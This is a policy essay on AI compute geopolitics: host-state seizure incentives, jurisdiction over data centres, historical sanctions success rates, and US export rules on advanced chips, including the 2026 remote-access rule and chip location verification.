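The history of oil suggests that formal ownership may give a host country little control. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares Middle Eastern oil concessions with the "sovereign AI" projects that technology companies sell to governments. New contracts in the 1970s appeared to favour the oil-producing countries, but countries that could not examine a company's operations had little more than "token authority" over it.

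Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the oil was already in the host country, whereas AI companies bring the resource with them. A host that expelled an oil company still had the oil, but one that expels a chip supplier has only the chips that have already arrived. The supplier therefore keeps more bargaining power than the oil companies did.

### Seizing chips or waiting for more

A host state considering seizure has to compare the chips it could take now with the deliveries it would lose. Suppose a foreign company runs 100 units of capacity in the country, and the host can use a quarter of them. While the deal lasts, total capacity doubles every year. If the host seizes the data centre, it gets all 100 units but no more deliveries. It then loses a fifth of the remaining capacity each year, or half if it cannot obtain repairs and software.

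The table adds up the computing that the host would get under these invented assumptions. One unit used for one year counts as 1.

| Total after | Deal continues | Seizure, with repairs and software | Seizure, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| Two years | 75 | 180 | 150 |
| Three years | 175 | 244 | 175 |
| Four years | 375 | 295 | 188 |

If the host can maintain the chips, seizing them gives it more computing than the deal for the first three years, but less by the end of the fourth. If it cannot, the deal matches seizure after three years. The supplier's control over repairs and software therefore makes seizure less attractive, although a government that needs computing urgently, for example in a war, might still choose it.

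The result depends heavily on growth. If the company had no plans to expand, the host would get only 100 from the deal over four years, and seizure would be better in every year. The calculation leaves out compensation claims, sanctions and the effect on other investors, all of which should discourage seizure.

The host's choice also depends on what it expects the supplier to do. If it expects deliveries to stop whatever it does, honouring the deal gives it a quarter of a shrinking fleet, or about 74 over four years, compared with 295 from seizing the chips. A supplier that threatens to cut off a host can therefore give it a reason to seize the chips first, unless the host believes that deliveries will continue if it honours the deal.

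### Three claims on one building

Governments other than the host state can also have a claim on a data centre. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu ask which country the computing power is in, which country the data centre's owner is from, and which country the chip supplier is from. These can be three different countries. For example, a data centre in Malaysia might have a French owner and American chips.

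Malaysia could claim authority because the site is on its territory. It could inspect the site, tax it, cut off its power or send in the police. France could claim authority because the operator is French, and could order the company to turn away a customer or hand over information. The United States could refuse a licence for the next shipment of chips or, under the November 2026 rule, for a new use of the chips already there.

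The operator's nationality is especially important under some laws, which Tech Policy Press describes as depending on who the provider is rather than where the data is. The US CLOUD Act compels American providers to disclose data under their control wherever they store it, and China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese companies to help with state intelligence work, including abroad. If the operator in Malaysia were American, the United States would have two of the three claims.

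Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, found that US companies ran nearly half of the non-US data centre projects in the study, measured by investment. They see these operators as a complement to export controls, because a chip licence mainly affects a data centre's future deliveries, while an operator can restrict computing power already running.

A legal claim does not guarantee control. Richardson and colleagues note that control also depends on a government's power to enforce its orders, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. The host country might order an operator to keep serving a customer while the operator's home state orders it to stop. The operator's local staff could then face arrest for obeying the home state, and its executives at home could face prosecution for obeying the host country.

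Technology companies have responded to these worries with products that promise local control. Stanford HAI, an AI institute, surveyed such offers from NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. These products can increase a country's control over its infrastructure and data, but the institute found that they often only change the form of its dependence. For example, a local company might run the data center and hold the encryption keys but still need an American supplier for its next chips.

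### Who gains when a building cannot move

Nobody can hide a data centre or carry it away, so the state where it is located can easily control it. A government that allows its companies to build data centres abroad gives up some control, since it cannot send its own inspectors or police there without the host state's permission.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host states could gain leverage over the United States if much of its AI industry came to depend on foreign sites. They could use that leverage during a diplomatic dispute, and relocating the data centres would be expensive for the United States. Even a close ally may have laws that require a company to disclose data or change how it operates.

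Computing work can be much easier to move than the data center that runs it. Brookings explains that training can take place far from a model's users, whereas services that answer users in real time work better nearby. An operator with spare capacity in another country could copy its models there and restart much of its work before a court decided who owned the original site. The host country would keep the building and perhaps the chips, but it could lose the service that made them useful.

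A fixed site is also an easy target for states that have no legal claim to it. An attacker can shut down a large cluster of chips by damaging its cooling systems, transformers or generators. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026. Reinforced buildings and air defences are expensive and may not stop a long series of cheap drone attacks. A host state's promise not to seize a data centre does not protect it from attack by others. If the United States concentrated important computing abroad, it might also have to defend the host countries.

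## What sanctions data show about threats and cut-offs

Researchers have compiled large datasets of sanctions cases, nearly all from before governments restricted AI chips. They disagree about how often sanctions work, mainly because they define success differently.

### The 34 per cent success rate

The best-known figure comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), which covers 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000. Some cases had several targets or phases, so the dataset has 204 observations. A case qualifies if a government deliberately withdrew customary trade or finance, or threatened to, to change another state's political behaviour. The book excludes ordinary trade negotiations and most export controls that only keep military goods from a country, but it includes the Western controls on the Soviet bloc and China during the Cold War because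 they were also meant to damage those economies.

Hufbauer and colleagues give each observation two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender achieved its goal and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiply the scores and count 9 or more as a success. An observation therefore just counts as a success if the sender achieved part of its goal (3) and sanctions contributed substantially (3), but counts as a failure, with a score of 8, if the sender achieved everything (4) and sanctions made little difference (2). By this measure, sanctions succeeded in 70 of 204 observations, or 34 per cent. Senders achieved at least part of their goal, with or without help from sanctions, in 54 per cent.

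The table shows success rates by the sender's goal and by its relations with the target before the dispute.

| Goal | All targets | Friendly | Neutral | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 51% | 50% | 68% | 13% |
| Change of regime, or democratisation | 31% | 46% | 22% | 15% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 21% | 20% | 33% | 0% |
| Weakening the target's military | 31% | 50% | 10% | 40% |
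| Other major policy change | 30% | 56% | 29% | 0% |
| All goals | 34% | 46% | 33% | 19% |

Some of these percentages rest on only a few cases. Most of the successes against hostile targets, including those in both world wars, also involved military force or the threat of it. Still, the pattern fits Drezner's expectation that allies concede more than adversaries. Friendly relations were still weakly associated with success when Hufbauer and colleagues controlled for trade and for economic damage to the target.

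### Pape's recount

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes in an earlier edition of the data, which covered 115 cases from 1914 to 1990. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand after the sender had threatened or imposed sanctions, and no other explanation for the concession was more credible.

Pape counted only five cases as successes. He attributed the outcome in 18 others to military force, a military threat or a foreign-backed coup. In eight, he found no meaningful concession. Six were commercial disputes, and the evidence in three was unclear. Five successes in 115 cases is a success rate of about 4 per cent, or 6 per cent excluding the 30 that he thought did not belong in the data.

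Most of the five successes were small. In 1933, for example, the Soviet Union released six British citizens it had accused of spying, and in 1979 Canada agreed not to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem. Pape rejected a more important case, the Suez crisis of 1956, in which the United States put economic pressure on Britain and France to withdraw from Egypt. He argued that they gave way because the Soviet Union had threatened them with nuclear attack.

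Kimberly Ann Elliott, who helped compile the original data, replied that the study had asked whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, not whether they caused it. Pape defended his findings in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998). Elliott's question is useful to a government that plans to combine sanctions with other pressure. Pape's question, whether sanctions caused the outcome, is closer to the situation of a government that intends only to withhold chips. But his test is strict, because it gives sanctions no credit when a military threat was the more likely cause, even if sanctions alone would eventually have worked.

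The two sides also disagree about whether more damage brings more compliance. Hufbauer and colleagues found that, excluding Iraq, successful sanctions cost targets about twice as large a share of national income as failed ones. Pape found no statistically significant relationship, and pointed out that Iraq had lost 48 per cent of its national income for more than five years without giving in.

Pape excluded strategic embargoes, which deny an adversary critical goods for its military, because they do not depend on the target's behaviour. By that rule, the US restrictions on the chipmaker SMIC would count as neither a success nor a failure of sanctions. These success rates are therefore weak evidence of whether denial works.

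### Threats that senders never carried out

Only 11 of the cases that Hufbauer and colleagues studied involved a threat without any sanctions. Nine of these succeeded, compared with 61 of the other 193 observations, or 32 per cent. The two failures were a Western threat against East Germany over the Berlin Wall and a Soviet threat against Romania. Hufbauer and colleagues call the nine successes "easy victories" over targets that were probably ready to change their policies anyway. At least one of the nine is also disputed. Hufbauer and colleagues say Greece ended its border clashes with Bulgaria in 1925 because the League of Nations threatened sanctions and a naval blockade, but Pape says the League had rejected sanctions and relied on a show of naval force.

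*Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers far more threats. Of its 1,412 cases, 845 led to sanctions and 567, or 40 per cent, ended with a threat alone. The dataset includes trade disputes, which make up almost half of the cases.

A case in this dataset begins when a sender threatens or imposes sanctions and demands a change in the target's behaviour. An official's statement or a draft law can count as a threat if it identifies the offending behaviour. The case ends when the target satisfies the sender, or when the sender lifts the sanctions or abandons the threat. Morgan and colleagues treat a threat as abandoned after a year without news of it. They also record whether the target gave way before or after sanctions began.

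In some of the 567 cases the sender gave up, so not all of them are successes. Some laws threaten every country at once, for example with sanctions for testing a nuclear weapon. Morgan and colleagues count such a threat only for countries that break the law. Counting every country that obeyed would credit the threat with preventing tests that most countries had never planned.

### Who is left when sanctions begin

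If a threat of sanctions works, the sender does not impose them, so a count of imposed sanctions leaves that target out. The targets that remain are the ones that refused, perhaps because they had good substitutes, strongly objected to the demand or did not trust the sender to restore access.

The compliance condition shows how large this selection effect could be. In its starting case, a target makes any concession that costs it less than 4.2. Suppose a sender threatens 100 such targets, with costs of conceding spread evenly from 0 to 10. The 42 with costs below 4.2 concede immediately. The sender then cuts off the other 58, which now know the threat was serious. For them, the chance of punishment rises from 0.8 to 1. This raises the largest acceptable concession to 5.4, so another 12 concede.

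In an invented example, a sender threatens 100 targets with sanctions. Of these, 42 yield to the threat, and 12 of the other 58 yield after the sender imposes sanctions. The sender gets its way with 54 targets, but a researcher who counted only imposed sanctions would find 12 successes in 58 cases, or 21 per cent. Counting this way would understate the sender's success whenever some targets yield to a threat.

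Missing cases can also make threats look more effective than they are. Hufbauer and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overlooked private threats that senders never carried out, and Morgan and colleagues searched mainly news archives. A private threat that failed and the sender quietly dropped would be missing from both datasets. More cases may be missing for technology controls in particular, because BIS usually keeps its "is informed" letters confidential.

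### What export controls cost the sender's companies

*Securing Technological Leadership?*, by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, examines American companies whose Chinese customers had come under US export controls. It covers which customers the suppliers kept or gained, how their share prices moved compared with what investors would normally have expected, and what happened to profits, employment and bank lending.

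The suppliers stopped selling to the restricted customers, as the US government intended. Crosignani and colleagues reported in a 2024 version of the study that the suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls did not cover. According to *Export Restrictions Have Real Costs for U.S. Companies, Report Finds*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the suppliers were less likely to take on new Chinese customers because they feared these buyers would pass on restricted technology.

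The 2024 version found no evidence that suppliers replaced their lost customers with buyers in the United States or friendly countries, and the current version says that they struggled to do so. The affected companies lost $130 billion in stock market value, an average of $857 million each. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell.

Companies usually describe their losses as lost sales, not as falls in market value. In May 2025, NVIDIA told investors that a new licence requirement for its H20 chip would reduce its sales in the next quarter by about $8 billion. A company loses less than the sale price if it avoids the expense of making the product or finds another buyer. NVIDIA had designed the H20 for China, so it was hard to sell elsewhere, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for unwanted stock and supply commitments. The $130 billion fall in market value reflects what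 investors expect companies to lose in all future years, including from controls that the government has not yet imposed, so it does not measure a year's lost sales or money already lost.

These losses can weaken later threats, because a target that expects opposition at home to a cut-off has reason to doubt that it will last. Hufbauer and colleagues compare sanctions to an unfair tax on the few industries that lose business. American farmers and exporters objected strongly to President Carter's 1980 grain embargo against the Soviet Union. In 1985, Congress limited embargoes that single out farm goods to 60 days unless it voted to extend them, and restricted the president's power to break existing export contracts.

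### Finding pressure in company documents

In *Geoeconomic Pressure*, Clayton, Coppola and colleagues (2025) tried to detect threats that governments never turn into formal policy. They used large language models to read what companies tell investors and what analysts write about them. The models recorded which government applied pressure, whom it targeted, which products were involved and how the company responded. Columbia Business School reports a sample of more than 800,000 earnings calls and reports from 2008 to 2025, and Maggiori (2026), in a presentation of the paper, gives a later sample of about 1.2 million.

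Manela (2025), discussing *Geoeconomic Pressure*, notes that most of the pressure came from the United States and China, mainly against each other. Companies responded to tariffs mainly by changing prices, and to export controls mainly by investing in research and development. Pflueger (2026), in her *Discussion* of the same paper, specifies that the companies doing this research were the targets of the controls. Their response fits the prediction that repeated pressure encourages targets to develop substitutes, although companies' promises to investors do not show that the research succeeded.

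The method can mislead because executives may blame a government for losses that had other causes, or keep quiet about a threat they settled in private. A company's complaint about pressure also does not show that anyone made a concession. The data are therefore better evidence of how common pressure is, and how companies adapt to it, than of how often it works.

### How far the averages apply to AI computing

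The overall success rate of 34 per cent is a poor forecast for any particular dispute over chips. A US request that a friendly Gulf state change its security rules resembles the modest demands on friendly targets, which succeeded half the time. A demand that China change a major policy resembles a group of cases in which no sanctions succeeded. The targets in these datasets are governments, but many AI restrictions fall on companies, which may have much less reason to resist.

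The small number of chip suppliers should make a cut-off more damaging than most past sanctions. Sanctions cost the target more than 2 per cent of national income in only about a quarter of the observations that Hufbauer and colleagues studied, partly because targets found other suppliers or smuggled goods. But national income is a poor measure of harm in this industry, because a country's AI companies could lose chips they badly need while its economy as a whole barely changes. Past cases therefore do not closely match this kind of loss.

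Timing matters more when technology advances quickly. The eight cases that Pape judged successful or unclear lasted 14 months on average, compared with 30 months for the 18 that he attributed to force. He took this to suggest that sanctions work fairly quickly if they work at all. A ban on chip sales does little harm at first and more each year, whereas a country that loses its supplier of grain or oil can often recover by finding another.

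The closest precedent for closing a cloud account may be freezing a bank account, which also takes effect at once and is easy to reverse. Hufbauer and colleagues argue that financial sanctions are easier to enforce and harder to evade than trade bans. In their regressions, though, purely financial sanctions were not significantly more successful than other kinds.

They believe that the US freeze on Iranian assets in 1979 played an important part in ending the hostage crisis at the American embassy in Tehran. Pape considers the same case a success for Iran, because the United States had to lift its sanctions, freeze the former shah's assets and block American claims against Iran to get the hostages back. Freezing the assets of Panama and Haiti did not bring down their military rulers.

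## What the licensing rules make conditional

An export rule gives the United States leverage only if a buyer, or the buyer's government, can do something to improve its position. If officials would refuse every application regardless of what the applicant did, the rule simply denies access. Since January 2025, BIS has published two rules that set terms for advanced chips across most of the world: the AI Diffusion Framework, which it never enforced, and the remote-access rule of November 2026.

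### Three tiers of countries

The Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) five days before it left office. The framework required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on where the buyer was based.

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally receive chips without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of Group D:5, including China, and the framework did not change the strict controls already on them. All other countries, including Poland, Israel, India, Singapore and the UAE, were in the middle tier.

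A middle-tier country could get chips by several routes. The table converts the limits into H100s, at 15,832 TPP each.

| Route | Largest amount | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Small order | 26.9 million TPP a year for each customer, or about 1,700 H100s | The exporter notifies BIS |
| Licence within the national cap | 790 million TPP for each country from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s | BIS approves the application |
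| Licence within a raised cap | About 100,000 H100s for each country | The country's government signs an agreement with Washington |
| National data-centre authorisation | About 320,000 H100s for each company over two years | The company meets US security standards |
| Universal data-centre authorisation | 7 per cent of a company's worldwide AI computing power in any one middle-tier country | The company is based in the top tier, meets the security standards and keeps at least 75 per cent of its computing power there |

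The universal authorisation suited large cloud companies. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 750,000 in the top tier. It could have put no more than 70,000 in any one middle-tier country, so it would have needed at least four such countries to place the other 250,000. The country cap also limited the threats a middle-tier government could make, because it would have had at most 7 per cent of the company's computing power on its territory.

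The framework also created the control on model weights, which covered closed models (those whose weights are not published) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS did not restrict open-weight models or API access, so foreign customers could have kept using the best American models through their developers' servers. That is the kind of access a supplier can most easily withdraw.

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and training might achieve 40 per cent of that rate. A customer with 1,700 H100s would then need roughly 4.7 years to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so small orders posed little risk of producing a model above it. A single cluster of 50,000 H100s could reach it in about two months. BIS expected the national caps to keep middle-tier countries "short of the frontier". That expectation depended on deliveries being spread over three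 years, several buyers sharing the chips, and the largest American models continuing to grow.

### What a middle-tier country could gain

According to the Biden White House, a government could double its national cap under the framework by signing an agreement that aligned its export controls, clean energy policy and technology security with those of the United States. Companies could escape the cap by meeting the security standards. The Bureau of Industry and Security intended the caps partly as an incentive, writing that they would "encourage such entities to meet the conditions" for authorisation.

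Both offers had the clear terms that Schelling thought compellence needs, since a government or company could learn in advance what it had to do and how many chips it would get. An agreement between governments would let a country buy about 50,000 more H100s, while a single approved company could buy about 320,000. A government that mainly wanted more computing power might therefore have gained more by helping a local company qualify than by changing its own policies.

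The assurance was weaker because BIS set the national caps only up to 2027. A country that tightened its export controls in 2025 would have had no promised allocation in 2028, when its new data centres would still have needed replacement chips.

### Why allies objected and BIS never enforced the framework

Buyers in India and Malaysia had not needed licences for these chips before. The framework took away their unlimited access and offered part of it back in return for cooperation. By Baldwin's test, which compares a measure with what the target expected, that is closer to a punishment than a reward. The Gulf states already needed licences, so a published route to large orders could have been an improvement for them.

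The tiers also divided the European Union. To receive chips without a licence, a German data centre would have had to certify that, unless BIS agreed, it would not rent a Polish company enough computing power to train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold. The European Commission objected that EU countries should be able to buy American chips without limits. Companies also protested, according to Morrison Foerster.

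Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework and planned to repeal it. It argued that the rules would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The announcement coincided with President Trump's visit to the Middle East and with new commitments by American companies to build AI infrastructure there, according to Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

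Nobody can therefore say whether middle-tier governments would have changed their policies for a larger cap. The repeal may still have affected what they expect from later offers. A government that had started to align its export controls with Washington's would have seen the reward disappear within four months, so it would have lost nothing by waiting.

### The draft of March 2026

In March 2026, news reports described a draft rule that would have tied large chip orders to commitments by foreign governments and to investment in the United States. The Diffusion Framework had required better security, which reduces the risk of exporting the chips. Investment does not reduce that risk, so the United States would have been demanding it in exchange for access to the chips.

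BIS cited investment when it gave the UAE special terms in July 2026, so the administration has used the idea of an investment requirement in at least one individual deal. But BIS did not include such a requirement in the licence review criteria in its November 2026 rule.

### How the remote-access rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It mainly targets Chinese companies that rent chips they cannot buy. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips.

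Suppose a data centre in Japan wants to buy more American chips and already rents some of its capacity to a company in Shanghai. The supplier first has to find out how much computing power the data centre provides, or will provide, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a Group D:5 country such as China. The supplier needs a licence if it knows that the total exceeds 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s.

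The data centre could have thousands more H100s for other customers without affecting the result, because the threshold applies to the access that the restricted companies receive, not to the data centre's size. Fewer chips are needed if they are newer, and the National Law Review calculates that 334 B200s, or four racks of 72 B300s, would be enough. At 36,000 TPP per B200, Tencent's 15,000 chips come to 540 million TPP, or 45 times the threshold.

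The threshold is low compared with the computing power needed to train a leading model. On the assumptions above, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore covers many customers that adapt existing models or run finished ones.

Splitting the work between sites does not necessarily avoid the rule. BIS counts "linked data centers" together, meaning those that share resources and workloads over a network as if they were one facility. The definition depends on these links, so it may miss a customer that rents 700 H100s from each of several unrelated providers. Heim and Egan warned about this kind of splitting in 2023.

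The licence requirement also applies if the Japanese data centre rents to a local firm that trains models for the company in Shanghai, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

The supplier has to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in Macau or a Group D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. BIS also issued guidance on ownership on 31 May 2026.

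If the data centre takes on the Shanghai company only after the chips have arrived, the data centre itself needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing them. BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", which in the export regulations covers a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country.

Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to these companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS does not define the phrase, though A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that it probably includes anything above 12 million TPP. BIS cannot switch off chips in a foreign building, so it warns that an operator that continues without a licence may "face future export restrictions". This threat is weaker against an operator that already has all the chips it wants than against one that plans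 to expand.

BIS made one exception, for systems that only rank or recommend products, services or content. A Chinese shopping company can still rent thousands of chips to choose which products to show its customers, provided the supplier reports the arrangement. The exception does not cover chatbots, because it excludes systems that generate text, images or software.

BIS will review applications for all other uses case by case. It still applies a presumption of denial to shipments of the strongest chips to China, according to A&O Shearman's summary of the review policies. Under the written rules, a Chinese company therefore has a better chance of renting these chips abroad than of importing them. Officials could use this discretion to reward some customers or host countries, but they have not published standards that a Chinese company could follow to earn approval.

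The rule also removed the Diffusion Framework's country tiers, small-order exception, data-centre authorisations and control on model weights. BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

### Five countries with new licence requirements

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the data centre has no Chinese customers. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that runs data centres in Malaysia, has attracted attention. It bought more than $4.8 billion of NVIDIA chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), and denies diverting any to China.

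These licences are the rule's clearest attempt to influence governments. Officials will consider how well a country's export controls work and how far it cooperates with BIS on enforcement, according to the National Law Review. A government could therefore help its companies get chips by inspecting data centres or sharing information about suspicious buyers. If a country tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict imports from it, reduce its standing in the export control system or put the companies involved on the Entity List.

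The Diffusion Framework had set a number of chips for each condition. Under the November rule, Malaysia cannot know how many more licences a given reform would bring. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, but the rule's summary gives no criteria for removing them. Because the terms are vague, officials can ask for more later, which weakens the assurance that reform will be rewarded.

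In a cautious first response, Singapore's government said it was talking to US authorities about the rule and looking for ways to secure "trusted access" for local companies, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. Singapore had also complained that US agencies did little to help its investigation into server purchases. If cooperation on enforcement decides who gets licences, the two governments may disagree about which of them has failed to cooperate.

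Companies based in the United States do not need these country licences, as long as their suppliers report the shipments every month. A Malaysian cloud company therefore has to wait for approval, while Amazon or Microsoft can expand nearby without it. This should increase the share of the region's computing power run by American companies, which the US government can give orders to directly. The exemption still does not let them serve Chinese customers freely. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the 12 million TPP limit has no exception for data centres run by American companies.

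### Rentals inside the United States

The rule does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in a data centre in Virginia. BIS controls exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and chips installed in Virginia have not left the United States. According to the National Law Review, nothing in the rule's wording extends it to such rentals. Tan adds that BIS has few tools for restricting these rentals, because selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company's parent is foreign.

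A Chinese company that loses its capacity in Malaysia could therefore try to rent in Virginia. Tan warned in May 2026 that blocking access only abroad would encourage this, although Chinese companies probably prefer other countries because US intelligence agencies have more power to collect information inside the United States. If the customers did move, the cut-off would have less effect, but the US government could see more of what they were doing, and the data centres would be within reach of its courts and police.

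### The dispute over legal authority

IAPS lists opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which BIS left cloud services outside its controls. WilmerHale quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

BIS now argues that its October 2023 rule already covered some rentals. That rule required a licence to export chips "for an entity" based in Macau or a Group D:5 country. BIS says this included chips for a foreign data centre if such an entity bought them or used more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves.

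These companies have some grounds to object. When BIS issued the 2023 rule, it asked the public how it should address rented computing power, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023). If the rule had already banned the largest rentals, BIS might have been expected to say so. But in May 2025 BIS warned that companies could face penalties for providing chips that they knew would train models for Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past rentals "contestable".

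Some of the new requirements have firmer legal support than others. BIS's authority is clearest when it refuses to let a supplier ship chips to a data centre with prohibited customers, because the shipment is an ordinary export. Tan thought BIS could already restrict foreign data centres by attaching conditions to chip licences. BIS's authority over new rentals of chips that are already abroad is less certain. A change of end use counts as a transfer, but BIS had long advised that providing computing power was a service outside the regulations. The legal basis for the 90-day deadline is even less certain. WilmerHale note that BIS does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift for a data centre that only continues an existing service.

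BIS had supported a bill to settle the question, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law. An earlier version passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but stalled in the Senate, and the House passed a new version in January 2026. The new version would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to controlled items when their use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). This authority would extend to data centres inside the United States.

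The House and Senate texts cover different services. The Senate version includes only infrastructure as a service, in which the customer rents mostly bare machines. A Chinese company could avoid it by training the same model on a managed platform, so IAPS recommends adding platform as a service. The House version also appears to include finished software, which could give BIS clear authority over access to AI models, an explicit basis that the June 2026 letter to Anthropic lacked.

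By early December 2026, the Senate had not passed the Remote Access Security Act. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House added provisions on Chinese access to overseas data centres to one of these, the AI Overwatch Act. That act could therefore provide some of the missing authority even if the Remote Access Security Act fails.

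The administration was also divided. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." A data centre operator that needs more American chips takes a serious risk if it ignores the deadline and waits for a court to decide, even if it concludes from this division that the enforcing agency has little enthusiasm for the rule.

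### Whether to close the cloud route early

In Tan's account of the debate over closing the cloud route, supporters argue that a Chinese company has little reason to make concessions for a chip licence while it can rent better chips in Malaysia. Removing that option makes the licence more valuable, especially for chips only slightly better than China's own. Tan also suggests that Congress could strengthen the US position by giving BIS the power to restrict rentals, even if BIS never used it.

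Opponents reply that the United States can "pull this lever only once". If China's AI development became much more threatening, Washington could quickly reduce China's computing power by ending the rentals. After that, it could no longer use the threat of a cut-off as leverage. An early cut-off would also give China more time and more reason to develop its own chips.

The compliance condition can help distinguish these arguments. In the table below, access to American chips, bought or rented, is worth 10 to a Chinese company. Foreign rentals alone are worth 8, and Chinese chips are worth 4. As before, r is the chance that the company ends up without access if it refuses a demand, and c is that chance if it complies. All the numbers are invented.

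| Situation | r | c | Best substitute | Largest concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals stay open whatever the company does | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 1.4 |
| Rentals are open, but the sender threatens to close them | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Rentals are closed, and the company trusts an offer to reopen them | 1 | 0.1 | 4 | 5.4 |
| Rentals are closed, and the company doubts the offer | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 3.0 |
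| Rentals are closed, and Chinese chips have improved | 1 | 0.1 | 8 | 1.8 |

An unrestricted cloud route undermines chip licences, but a believable threat to close it would recover most of the lost leverage. Closing it would add a little more, because the company would no longer doubt the threat. That extra leverage disappears if the company also stops believing that concessions would restore its access, or if it uses the time to find a better substitute.

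The claim that this leverage works only once is therefore too strong. A sender can cut off supply and then bargain over restoring it, and case-by-case review allows BIS to do this one customer at a time. The sender cannot surprise the target again, however. The advantage of surprise was already shrinking before November because Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve overseas capacity before the rule arrived, according to a Reuters report cited by The Tech Portal.

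Restricting rentals has other drawbacks for the United States. Cloud providers can see some of what their customers do, and US law lets intelligence agencies demand information about foreigners abroad from American providers. The United States loses access to some of that information when the customers leave. China could also retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in many magnets and electronics.

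Tan expects some foreign data centres to prefer Chinese chips if checking every customer becomes too expensive. A shortage of Chinese chips for export limits that option for now, so Washington's position in Southeast Asia depends partly on how long the shortage lasts.

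## Technical evidence on withdrawing access after delivery

BIS can refuse to license a data centre's next order of chips, but it cannot switch off the ones already there. Engineers have proposed adding that ability in steps. A supplier would first check a chip's location, then confirm that the location report came from that chip running unaltered software, and finally require a valid licence for the chip to run at full speed. Chips now on sale support the first two steps to some extent. Only the licence requirement would make a sold chip as revocable as a cloud account. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 proposed controls and lists such licences among those that still lack a working prototype.

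### Timing a signal

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a way to check a chip's location. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 600 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server.

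Suppose BIS has licensed a chip for Malaysia and the landmark server is in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A reply after 2 milliseconds would rule out Shenzhen. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because busy networks and indirect cables also cause delays.

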